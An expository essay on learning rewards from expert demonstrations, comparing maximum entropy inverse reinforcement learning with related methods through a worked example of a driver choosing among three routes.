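# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning as answers to the ambiguity of expert demonstrations

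## Learning from demonstrations: the basic terms and an example

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert, usually a person, doing it. Someone drives a car, flies a model helicopter or ties a knot, instruments record the situations they encounter and the actions they take, and an algorithm uses the record to produce its own behaviour. Imitation learning is also called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) list it among the core techniques of robotics in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook.

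Demonstrations record what an expert did but not what the expert was trying to achieve. Two well-known methods handle this missing information differently. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed MaxEnt IRL, which infers a scoring rule that accounts for the demonstrations while assuming as little as possible beyond what they require. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, which trains a learner until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL does not aim to produce a reusable scoring rule.

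### Why demonstrate at all

A machine that learns by trial and error is usually given a score for what it does and searches for behaviour that scores well, but somebody has to write the score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why writing one is hard. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and far away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A score for driving needs a weight for each of these, to set exactly how much of one to give up for another. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could write those weights down with any confidence. They suggest that a driver really maximises something like personal happiness, but a goal that may be easy to put in English is no use to a program that needs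 a formula over positions and speeds.

In practice, engineers adjust the score by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng call this a significant barrier to wider use of the technology, though their evidence is anecdotal and comes from conversations with engineers and their own work with robots. Gleave and Toyer still described the difficulty in 2022, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they point out that even putting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial score when camera images are the only input. Demonstrations, by contrast, can be easy to collect. For example, a car manufacturer can record its customers driving.

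The argument doesn't apply to tasks with an undisputed score, such as Go and Atari games. For these, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that an expert is mainly useful for sparing the learner a lot of time-consuming exploration. The case for inferring what the expert wants is strongest when people can do a task well but can't say what makes a performance good.

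### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP includes a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions the agent can take. Ziebart and colleagues built one from the road network around Pittsburgh, with each road segment as a state and each possible transition between segments at an intersection as an action. Their MDP has more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

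Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On the Pittsburgh map they are trivial, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. They matter on the grid where Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm, because 30 per cent of attempted moves there failed and sent the agent in a random direction. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If something from the past matters, such as how much fuel is left, the modeller has to include it in the state. Another distribution, p₀(s), gives the chance of starting in each state.

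The score itself is the reward function r(s, a), a number for each state and action that says how good it is. Some authors attach rewards to states alone, and others, Ho and Ermon among them, write costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Rewards add up over time to the return:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end. If every episode stops after a few steps, one can set γ to 1 and ignore it.

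A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on (for a driver, simply a trip). Its probability is a product of terms:

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The π terms in this product are the probabilities of the agent's choices, and the other terms describe the environment. When outcomes are certain, every P term along a possible trajectory equals 1, so the starting state and the agent's choices determine the trajectory. If outcomes are random, an observer who sees an unusual trajectory has to consider whether it resulted from the agent's choices or from chance.

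An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for an optimal policy. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher returns.

One more piece of vocabulary makes rewards manageable. With 300,000 states, nobody wants to infer 300,000 unrelated numbers from a few thousand trips. Researchers therefore often describe each state, or each state and action, by a short list of measurable properties called features, φ(s, a), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

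r(s, a) = θ₁ φ₁(s, a) + θ₂ φ₂(s, a) + …

Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which recorded how many miles of a trip fell on each category of road, sorted by type, speed and number of lanes, and how often the driver went straight on, turned left or right, or turned sharply left or right. The unknown is then a list of 22 weights, one for each feature. The feature expectation of a policy is the average total of each feature along its trajectories, discounted if the task uses discounting. Under a linear reward, the expected return is the sum of each weight multiplied by its feature expectation, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. But if the driver cares about something that no feature records, such as the view from a bridge, the weights cannot express it directly.

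### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning, the most direct use of demonstrations, ignores rewards and uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle project that Pomerleau described in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University, worked this way. According to Osa and colleagues, its neural network took an image of 30 by 32 points, passed it through a single layer of five hidden units and chose among 30 outputs to drive the vehicle. Abbeel and Ng tested a cruder version as a baseline, which copied the expert's action in states where the expert had been seen and picked an action at random in any other state.

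A table of copied actions does not specify an action for any state outside the table. A neural network can generalise to states that resemble the recorded ones, but it still learns only which action goes with which state and does not represent what the actions were for.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the reinforcement learning problem by starting from behaviour and inferring a reward function that the behaviour serves. Osa and colleagues trace the name to Russell in 1998 and the older, related problem of inverse optimal control to Kalman in 1964. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use IRL to acquire skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimising, which is of scientific interest even if nobody wants to imitate those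 systems.

The assumption that people act optimally is a strong one, and later work relaxed it. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, without necessarily succeeding. In their formulation, the learner has a set of the expert's trajectories and knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution, but not the reward.

Although the learner needs a policy in the end, the usual reason for learning a reward first is that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Abbeel and Ng observe that a car cannot repeat an expert's path along a highway because the traffic is different every time, but the wish to keep a safe distance applies in any traffic. Ziebart and colleagues relied on the same idea with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Strictly speaking, each destination defines a different decision process,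 and a policy copied from trips to the airport would be little help in reaching the stadium. But they assumed that a driver's feelings about left turns and interstates don't depend on where the passenger is going, so they learned a single set of weights from trips to many destinations.

This answer depends on having inferred a reward that still applies in other settings, which is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm includes a step that guesses at a reward, but they guarantee only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, and they say that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

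Ho and Ermon noted that many IRL algorithms run a full round of reinforcement learning inside every step of the inference, which takes a lot of computation, and that researchers then often judge the result by how well the final policy acts. They asked why a learner should recover a reward function at all if the aim is to act like the expert. I think the answer depends on what the learner has to do afterwards. Recovering the reward is hard to justify for a robot that will repeat one task in one setting, but it is the main goal for a learner that will face new roads and destinations, or for an observer who wants to understand the expert.

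The two methods differ on this point, but they are related. MaxEnt IRL keeps the reward and adds a principle for choosing among the many behaviours that fit the demonstrations. The 2008 version handled random outcomes only approximately. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) set out a version that handles them correctly, called maximum causal entropy IRL, or MCE IRL. Gleave and Toyer described it in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from MCE IRL by asking what policy one would get from running MCE IRL and then applying reinforcement learning to the reward it learns.

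### Entropy

The quantity in the name of the older method is Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us about the outcome. For a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. An outcome with probability zero contributes nothing.

The entropy of a fair coin toss is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or about 0.693. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy drops to about 0.325, because the outcome is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A fair coin has the highest entropy of any coin, and in general, if there are no other constraints, the distribution that spreads its probability evenly has the highest entropy.

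Mixing distributions tends to raise entropy. Suppose one coin lands heads nine times in ten and another lands tails nine times in ten. Each has an entropy of 0.325. If somebody picks one of the two at random and tosses it once, the result has an entropy of 0.693, the same as a fair coin's. Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of the distributions in it. Shannon entropy is also strictly concave, so if the constraints allow every mixture of the distributions they permit, only one permitted distribution can have the maximum entropy.

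### A driver with three routes

A small example can show what the two methods do. A driver regularly travels from A to B. One road goes there directly. Another leads to a junction, C, from which road 1 and road 2 both continue to B. The layout follows a diagram in Ziebart and colleagues' paper, but the label C and the trips below are invented.

An observer records ten trips:

| Route | Passes through C | Trips |
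|---|---|---|
| Direct | no | 2 |
| Through C, then road 1 | yes | 7 |
| Through C, then road 2 | yes | 1 |

The example is a decision process with three states, A, B and C. At A the driver chooses between the direct road and the road to C, and at C between road 1 and road 2. The trip ends at B. Each action always leads to the same state, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor can be 1 because no trip takes more than two steps. There are three possible trajectories, one for each row of the table.

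The observer records a single feature, whether the trip passes through C. It equals 1 on the step from A to C and 0 on every other step, so its total is 1 for a trip through C and 0 for a direct one. A reward built from this feature has one weight, θ, which represents how much the driver likes or dislikes going through C. Road 1 and road 2 get the same reward, although the driver took one of them seven times and the other once.

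Several explanations fit these trips. The driver may prefer road 1 and have missed the turning once. There may be a bakery on road 1, or roadworks that closed the junction on two of the ten days. Perhaps the driver hardly cares which road to take and the counts are mostly chance. An imitator could take road 1 every time, reproduce the proportions in the table, or treat the two roads out of C as interchangeable because the recorded feature does not distinguish them.

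What can the observer conclude from these ten trips about what the driver wants, and what should an imitator do when it starts from A?

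## What demonstrations leave undetermined

More trips would help the observer only a little, because four problems make it hard to infer what the driver wants from a record of behaviour. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Many policies have the same feature expectations. The record contains no information about places the driver never went. Finally, behaviour depends both on what the driver wants and on how well the driver plans.

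### Many rewards make one policy optimal

A simpler driver on the same map always takes the direct road. Suppose this driver's true reward is 1 for that road and 0 for every other step. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still cannot recover those numbers. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this difficulty back to Russell's 1998 paper.

The all-zero reward fits any demonstrations, including the driver's. The true reward multiplied by any positive number also fits the driver's. In an endless task with discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ). But the driver's routes differ in length, so adding a constant can change which one is best. With an extra 2 per step, the direct road earns 3 and a route through C earns 4, so the driver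 should take the longer route.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding bonus rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, which can backfire when the learner finds a way to collect bonuses without doing the task. Their safe bonuses come from a potential, a function h that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one:

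r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

[γ h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ [γ h(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ² [γ h(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

The γh(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γh(s₁) from the second, γ²h(s₂) cancels in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀh(s_T) − h(s₀) remains. In an endless task with bounded potentials and γ below 1, γᵀh(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. In a task that ends, one can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the return changes by −h(s₀) whatever the agent does after the start, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

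On the driver's map, let h be 5 at C and 0 at A and B. The reward is now 5 for the road from A to C, −5 for each road out of C, and still 1 for the direct road. Each route has the same total reward as before, but someone reading these numbers would conclude that the driver loves going to C and hates leaving it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy look optimal. An observer who knows the environment can make those assumptions, and then even more rewards fit the demonstrations. For example, giving road 2 a reward of −100 is neither rescaling nor shaping, but it would not change the route of the driver who always goes direct.

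Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They attach rewards to states, so the reward for being in s is the same whichever action the agent takes there, and only what follows can make one action better than another. Write V(s) for the expected return from s under the expert's policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

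Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. V is a linear function of the rewards, so the sum of two rewards that satisfy these inequalities satisfies them too, and so does any positive multiple. The solutions form a cone with the all-zero reward at its tip.

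### Many policies have the same feature expectations

Matching feature expectations avoids the need to pick a reward, but it does not determine a unique policy, because different policies can have the same feature expectations.

The original driver passed through C on eight trips out of ten, so the one recorded feature has an average of 0.8. Let q be the probability of taking road 1 at C. Every policy that goes to C 80 per cent of the time matches, whatever q is:

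| q | Direct | Road 1 | Road 2 | Average of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 0.875 (as recorded) | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |

Policies that never randomise can't match the expert's average here, because each has an average of 0 or 1. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem with mixtures, where the agent picks one policy at random, with set probabilities, before the trip and follows it throughout. A mixture that picks "always direct" with probability 0.2 and "always road 1" with probability 0.8 gives the last row of the table.

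A mixture of policies can match an expert's feature averages without behaving like the expert. For example, a highway driver might switch between the left and right lanes every minute. A mixture that keeps left on half its trips and right on the other half spends the same average time in each lane. If lane changes are not among the features, it matches the driver's averages exactly without ever changing lanes. Ziebart and colleagues objected that when the expert's behaviour is imperfect, matching generally requires mixtures, that many different mixtures can match, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing among them.

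### The record leaves out states the expert never visited

A policy affects the probability of a recorded trajectory only through the action probabilities it assigns in the states the expert visited. Two policies that agree in those states therefore fit the demonstrations equally well, however much they differ elsewhere.

The driver who always goes direct never reaches C, so a thousand more trips would not show which road this driver would take from there after a wrong turn. More data does help with places the expert visits rarely, but small samples are weak evidence. The original driver chose road 1 on seven of eight visits to C. Somebody who chose by tossing a fair coin would take road 1 on at least seven of eight visits with a probability of about 3.5 per cent, and somebody who takes road 1 with probability 0.7 would take it on exactly seven of eight visits about 20 per cent of the time.

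### Wants and planning ability show up together

An expert's actions depend on both their goal and how they pursue it. The driver may go through C because they like C or because they don't know about the direct road. In the extreme case, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the same reward with its sign reversed, so we cannot distinguish them from their behaviour without an assumption about how they plan. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how wrong the inferred reward can be when that assumption is false.

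### What matching features guarantees

Abbeel and Ng's case for doing without the true reward runs as follows.

1. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner can measure, r = w · φ. The learner does not know the weights w, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.
2. The expected return of any policy π is therefore w · μ(π).
3. The learner has a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E.
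4. The two expected returns differ by |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the length of w times ε, and the length of w is at most 1.

So the learner's return is within ε of the expert's under the true weights and under every other permitted set of weights. This holds even if the expert is bad, so an expert who drives badly by the standard of w will produce a learner who drives about equally badly.

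To find π̃, Abbeel and Ng start with an arbitrary policy and look for the weights under which the expert beats it by the largest margin. They compute an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list, and look for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. The loop stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. A person then picks an acceptable policy from the list, or the program mixes several to get close to μ_E. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* accurately describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's attempts. Abbeel and Ng make the same connection when they point out that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, can find the weights.

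The learner has to estimate μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations, m. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features, each between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return (ε = 1), the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations. That number is sufficient but very cautious. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles, and each learned policy visibly reproduced its style. However, they had no true reward to score the results against.

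The assumption most likely to fail is that the features cover everything the expert cares about. Suppose the driver gets a reward of 1 for passing a bakery on road 1, which averages 0.7 per trip. An imitator that goes to C 80 per cent of the time and always takes road 2 matches the recorded feature exactly but gets no reward from the bakery.

Abbeel and Ng call the damage a graceful degradation because the loss grows only in proportion to e, the largest part of the reward that the features miss in any one state. But expert and learner can still differ in return by as much as 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e when γ is 0.9, and e is not small when the features leave out something as important as pedestrians. One remedy is to give every state-action pair its own feature, which can represent any reward, but then the number of features k becomes enormous, and so does the number of demonstrations in the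 bound.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a useful test for whether this ambiguity is a problem. The ambiguity does not matter if every change to the reward that cannot be detected from the data also makes no difference to the intended use.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for an imitator that stays in the expert's environment. Rescaling and shaping the reward do not change which policies are optimal, and if the true reward is linear in the chosen features, any policy that matches the expert's feature expectations earns the same expected reward as the expert. The all-zero reward is still useless for training, because every policy is as good as the expert's under it.

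Two rewards that favour the same route on one map can favour different routes when the map changes. In the earlier example, the driver always goes direct, and the shaped reward gives 5 for the road to C and −5 for either road out. On the original map, every driver who took the road to C also had to take a road out, so the 5 and −5 cancelled. If roadworks now divert everyone on the road to C straight to B, the direct road is still better under the true reward, by 1 to 0. Under the shaped reward, the diverted road gives 5 without the −5, so a learner that kept this reward would switch routes.

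Watching the driver during the roadworks would expose the mistake, but an observer who sees only one fixed environment cannot make that check. According to the same paper, Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) found less ambiguity when they combined behaviour from several tasks.

Explaining the expert can be hard even when nothing changes. Two of Abbeel and Ng's simulator styles had the same recorded collision rate, 0.06. One driver left the verge on purpose to hit cars in the right lane, while the other kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic, hitting whatever was there. The learned weights did differ. The deliberate driver's weight for collisions was 0.108, the largest reported for that style. The careless driver's was 0.009, with 0.81 for the middle lane. That is encouraging, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the policy.

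### Choosing a reward by its margin

Anyone who needs a reward has to add a rule for choosing one. In 2000, Ng and Russell used a linear programme, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. Among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, they prefer those under which each of the expert's actions is better than the next-best action by a wide margin. They also prefer small rewards, so they subtract λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values from the objective. The user can adjust λ, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. An upper limit on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit.

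The driver who always goes direct shows how much these preferences decide. Keep the roads out of C at zero, and let the direct road earn x and the road to C earn y, both between −1 and 1. The programme maximises

(x − y) − λ(|x| + |y|).

If λ is below 1, the answer is x = 1 and y = −1, the limits of the allowed range. If λ is above 1, both are zero. The driver's behaviour, which is the same in both cases, determines which road ranks higher. The user determines the rest by choosing λ and the limits.

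The original driver poses a different problem because they used all three routes. If every trip was optimal, the three routes must have the same total reward, so the margin is zero.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, allow for such conflicts. They train on several maps at once, each with an example path, and look for one set of weights w that works on all of them. For each example path yᵢ they require

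w · f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y)

for every alternative path y. Here f(y) is the list of feature totals along y, and L(y) is a loss that measures how far y departs from the example, for instance by counting states that the expert avoided. A path that is very unlike the example must therefore lose by a wide margin. The slack ζᵢ lets an example violate the requirement at a price, and the method minimises the total price plus a penalty on large weights. All-zero weights no longer satisfy the requirement for free, since they leave the whole loss to be paid in slack.

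Training uses an ordinary route planner to find the best path with the loss added to the reward. The program then compares the features of that path with those of the example and adjusts the weights to raise the example's score. On satellite images, a single example path along a road trained the planner to follow roads in a region not used in training, while a different example, drawn through woodland, trained it to stay under the cover of trees.

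Suppose the method is applied to the ten trips with a loss of 1 for a wrong choice at A, 0 otherwise, and a heavy penalty on slack. The weight on passing through C is then 1, which satisfies the constraints from the eight trips through C but violates those from the two direct trips. A planner with this weight always goes through C, unlike the driver. The weight would be the same if the driver had gone through C on 99 trips out of 100, because the loss sets its scale. Ziebart and colleagues objected more generally that the method performs poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is common when experts are imperfect or information about the state is missing. They added that the method assigns no probabilities to paths.

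Ratliff and colleagues set out to reproduce behaviour and took no position on whether the expert has a true reward. Reproducing behaviour may be enough for a robot that has to cross a field, but not for an observer who wants to know how strongly the driver prefers C.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single answer. In their opening example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random to the same state or one of two others. A high reward at any of the three explains the behaviour, and they see no reason to prefer one. They start with a prior, the distribution that expresses what the observer believes beforehand, and update it with each observed action.

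The update requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. Theirs is

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R)),

where R is a candidate reward and Q* is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert nearly always picks the best action.

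Suppose the observer of the ten trips initially thinks it equally likely that passing through C is worth 1 or −1 to the driver, and considers no other values. Each trip through C multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e^α, and each direct trip divides them by the same factor. After eight trips through C and two direct trips, the odds are e^(6α), which is about 403 to 1 if α = 1 but less than 2 to 1 if α = 0.1. The conclusion drawn from the same trips therefore depends almost entirely on α, which is how competent the observer assumes the driver to be.

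The choice of prior also matters. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, and a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, for tasks where most states have negligible rewards. They prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The method's preference for small rewards therefore amounts to a belief about what experts want, and stating that belief as a prior at least lets people argue about it.

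A learner with a distribution over rewards must still choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that it should choose the optimal policy for the average reward, because the return of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. This is sound when the learner acts in the same environment, but the average reward can be a poor explanation of the expert's behavior, since averaging rival explanations may produce one that nobody would propose.

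Computing the average takes many samples, and the sampler must track the optimal policy as the reward changes. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less return. The experts in these tests were simulated agents, so the results don't show how well the method's model of how experts choose actions fits people. Ramachandran and Amir also left open how well a learned reward would work if the learner's environment had different transition probabilities from the expert's.

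Ziebart and colleagues found a flaw in the model of choice. If all three of the driver's routes are equally good, the two actions at A have the same Q*, so the direct road gets a probability of 50 per cent and the two routes through C get 25 per cent each. This problem, known as label bias, arises because the model divides probability separately at each junction. It can even make a worse route the most likely. If both routes through C earn 0.2, the direct road earns 0 and α is 1, the direct road gets about 45 per cent and each of the better routes about 27.5 per cent.

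## The maximum entropy principle applied to paths

Ziebart and colleagues avoided label bias by assigning probabilities to paths (complete trajectories) instead of to the actions at each junction. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations. Many distributions over paths meet that requirement, so Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the maximum entropy principle, a rule borrowed from physics.

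The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy in 1957 for finding a probability distribution when only the averages of a few quantities are known. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among all those with the known averages. Jaynes used it to treat statistical mechanics as a problem of inference, in which a physicist knows the average energy of a system but not its exact state.

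For the driver, matching the average fixes the direct road's share at 20 per cent, but not how the other 80 per cent divides between road 1 and road 2. Entropy is highest when the two roads get equal shares, so the principle assigns them 40 per cent each, for an entropy of 1.055. The recorded shares of 70 and 10 per cent have an entropy of 0.802, and putting all 80 per cent on road 1 gives 0.500.

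Ziebart and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that any other distribution would introduce a preference among paths that the features do not imply. A counting argument makes this more concrete. Suppose you know only that eight of ten trips went through C. Of the 11,520 sequences of ten trips that fit, 3,150 use each road out of C four times, while only 360 use road 1 seven times and road 2 once. With more trips, a growing majority of the sequences are close to an even split. But the count assumes that the driver was equally likely beforehand to produce any sequence, and it depends on which routes are listed.

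### From the constraint to a formula

Let P(ζ) be the probability of path ζ, f(ζ) the list of its feature totals, and f̃ the expert's average totals. We assume for now that each action has only one possible outcome. We maximise the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Ziebart and colleagues state the solution without deriving it. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derive the solution to a slightly more general problem using Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for optimising under constraints.

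1. Add each constraint to the objective with a multiplier in front, θ for the features (one number per feature) and λ for the total probability:

   −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

2. Set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

   −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

3. Solve for P(ζ), which gives e^(λ−1) · exp(θ · f(ζ)).

4. The first factor is the same for every path, so the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines it:

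   P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′.

The normalising sum Z(θ) is called the partition function. θ · f(ζ) is the path's return under a linear reward, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret θ as the expert's reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The problem in step 1 is to find a distribution over paths, without specifying a reward or goal. Solving it gives the weights as the multipliers that enforce the feature averages.

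On the driver's map, each of the two routes through C has a total reward of θ and the direct road has a reward of 0. The share of trips through C is 2e^θ / (1 + 2e^θ). Setting this to 0.8 gives e^θ = 2, so θ, the weight on passing through C, is ln 2, or about 0.693.

If the driver had gone through C on two trips out of three, the weight would be zero, because an even spread over the three routes already sends two thirds of the trips through C. The weight therefore measures how far the driver departs from an even spread over the listed paths. Equivalently, it is the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required share of trips through C rises. Raising that share from 80 to 81 per cent lowers the highest attainable entropy by about 0.007.

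### The worst-case defence

A second argument for the principle treats the observer as a forecaster who announces a probability for every route before the driver chooses one. The forecaster's log loss is −ln q, where q is the probability announced for the chosen route. The loss is 0.916 if the driver takes a route announced at 40 per cent, and 2.303 if the route was announced at 10 per cent.

Suppose the forecaster is sure of the 80 per cent but has no idea how the driver chooses at C. The table gives the average loss per trip of two forecasts under three possibilities.

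| Forecast (road 1 / road 2 / direct) | Driver always takes road 1 at C | Takes road 1 seven times in eight | Always takes road 2 at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 1.055 | 1.055 | 1.055 |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 0.607 | 0.802 | 2.164 |

The maximum entropy forecast has the same expected loss under every distribution that matches the known feature averages. The logarithm of the maximum entropy distribution is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so the forecast's expected loss depends on the true distribution only through those averages, and it always equals the maximum entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) uses this property to give a short proof that no other forecast has a smaller worst-case expected loss. The true distribution could be the maximum entropy distribution, and the best forecast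 is always the true distribution. Any other forecast would then have an expected loss above the maximum entropy, so its worst case is also above it.

The argument is sound, but it applies to a forecaster who knows only the averages. The observer of the ten trips also saw the driver take road 1 on seven of eight visits to C, but the principle does not use this because the observer did not record it as a feature. The argument also depends on choosing log loss, which Grünwald and Dawid consider clearly appropriate for problems such as data compression and gambling. They show that other losses lead to other definitions of entropy. For a navigation system that recommends a single route, the relevant loss might be whether the route is right. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should use the principle, but they note that guarding against the worst case has its own problems and that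 maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

### Fitting the weights

With more than one feature there is rarely a neat solution like ln 2, and a computer has to search for the weights. The search turns out to be maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical practice of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. For a distribution of the form derived above, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

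L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient of L is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model, the program raises the weight on motorways. The gradient is zero when the counts agree, which is the original constraint. Since ln Z is a convex function, L has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck.

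For the driver, suppose the search starts at θ = 0. The model then goes through C on 66.7 per cent of trips and the expert on 80 per cent, so the gradient is 0.133 and the weight should rise. At θ = 1 the model goes through C on 84.5 per cent of trips and the gradient is −0.045. The gradient is zero at θ = ln 2.

With only ten trips, the 80 per cent share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and shares within one standard error correspond to weights from roughly 0 to 1.8. To account for such errors, Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire, which shows that requiring the feature averages to match only within a margin gives the same likelihood problem with an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They also note that with bounded features, the error in the averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so an observer can record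 many features without needing vastly more trips.

### What the features decide

The fitted model assigns road 1 and road 2 equal probability because its only feature does not distinguish them. These ten trips are about 12.6 times as probable under the recorded proportions as under the fitted model.

An observer who suspects there is a bakery on road 1 can add a second feature that equals 1 for trips on that road. The model then matches the recorded share of trips on each road exactly. The weight on road 1 is ln 7, or about 1.95, and the weight on passing through C changes from ln 2 to −ln 2. The sign changes because road 2, the only route through C that doesn't use road 1, has half as many trips as the direct road. Adding the feature therefore changes the observer's conclusion from "the driver likes C" to "the driver dislikes C but likes road 1", even though the trips and the principle are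 the same.

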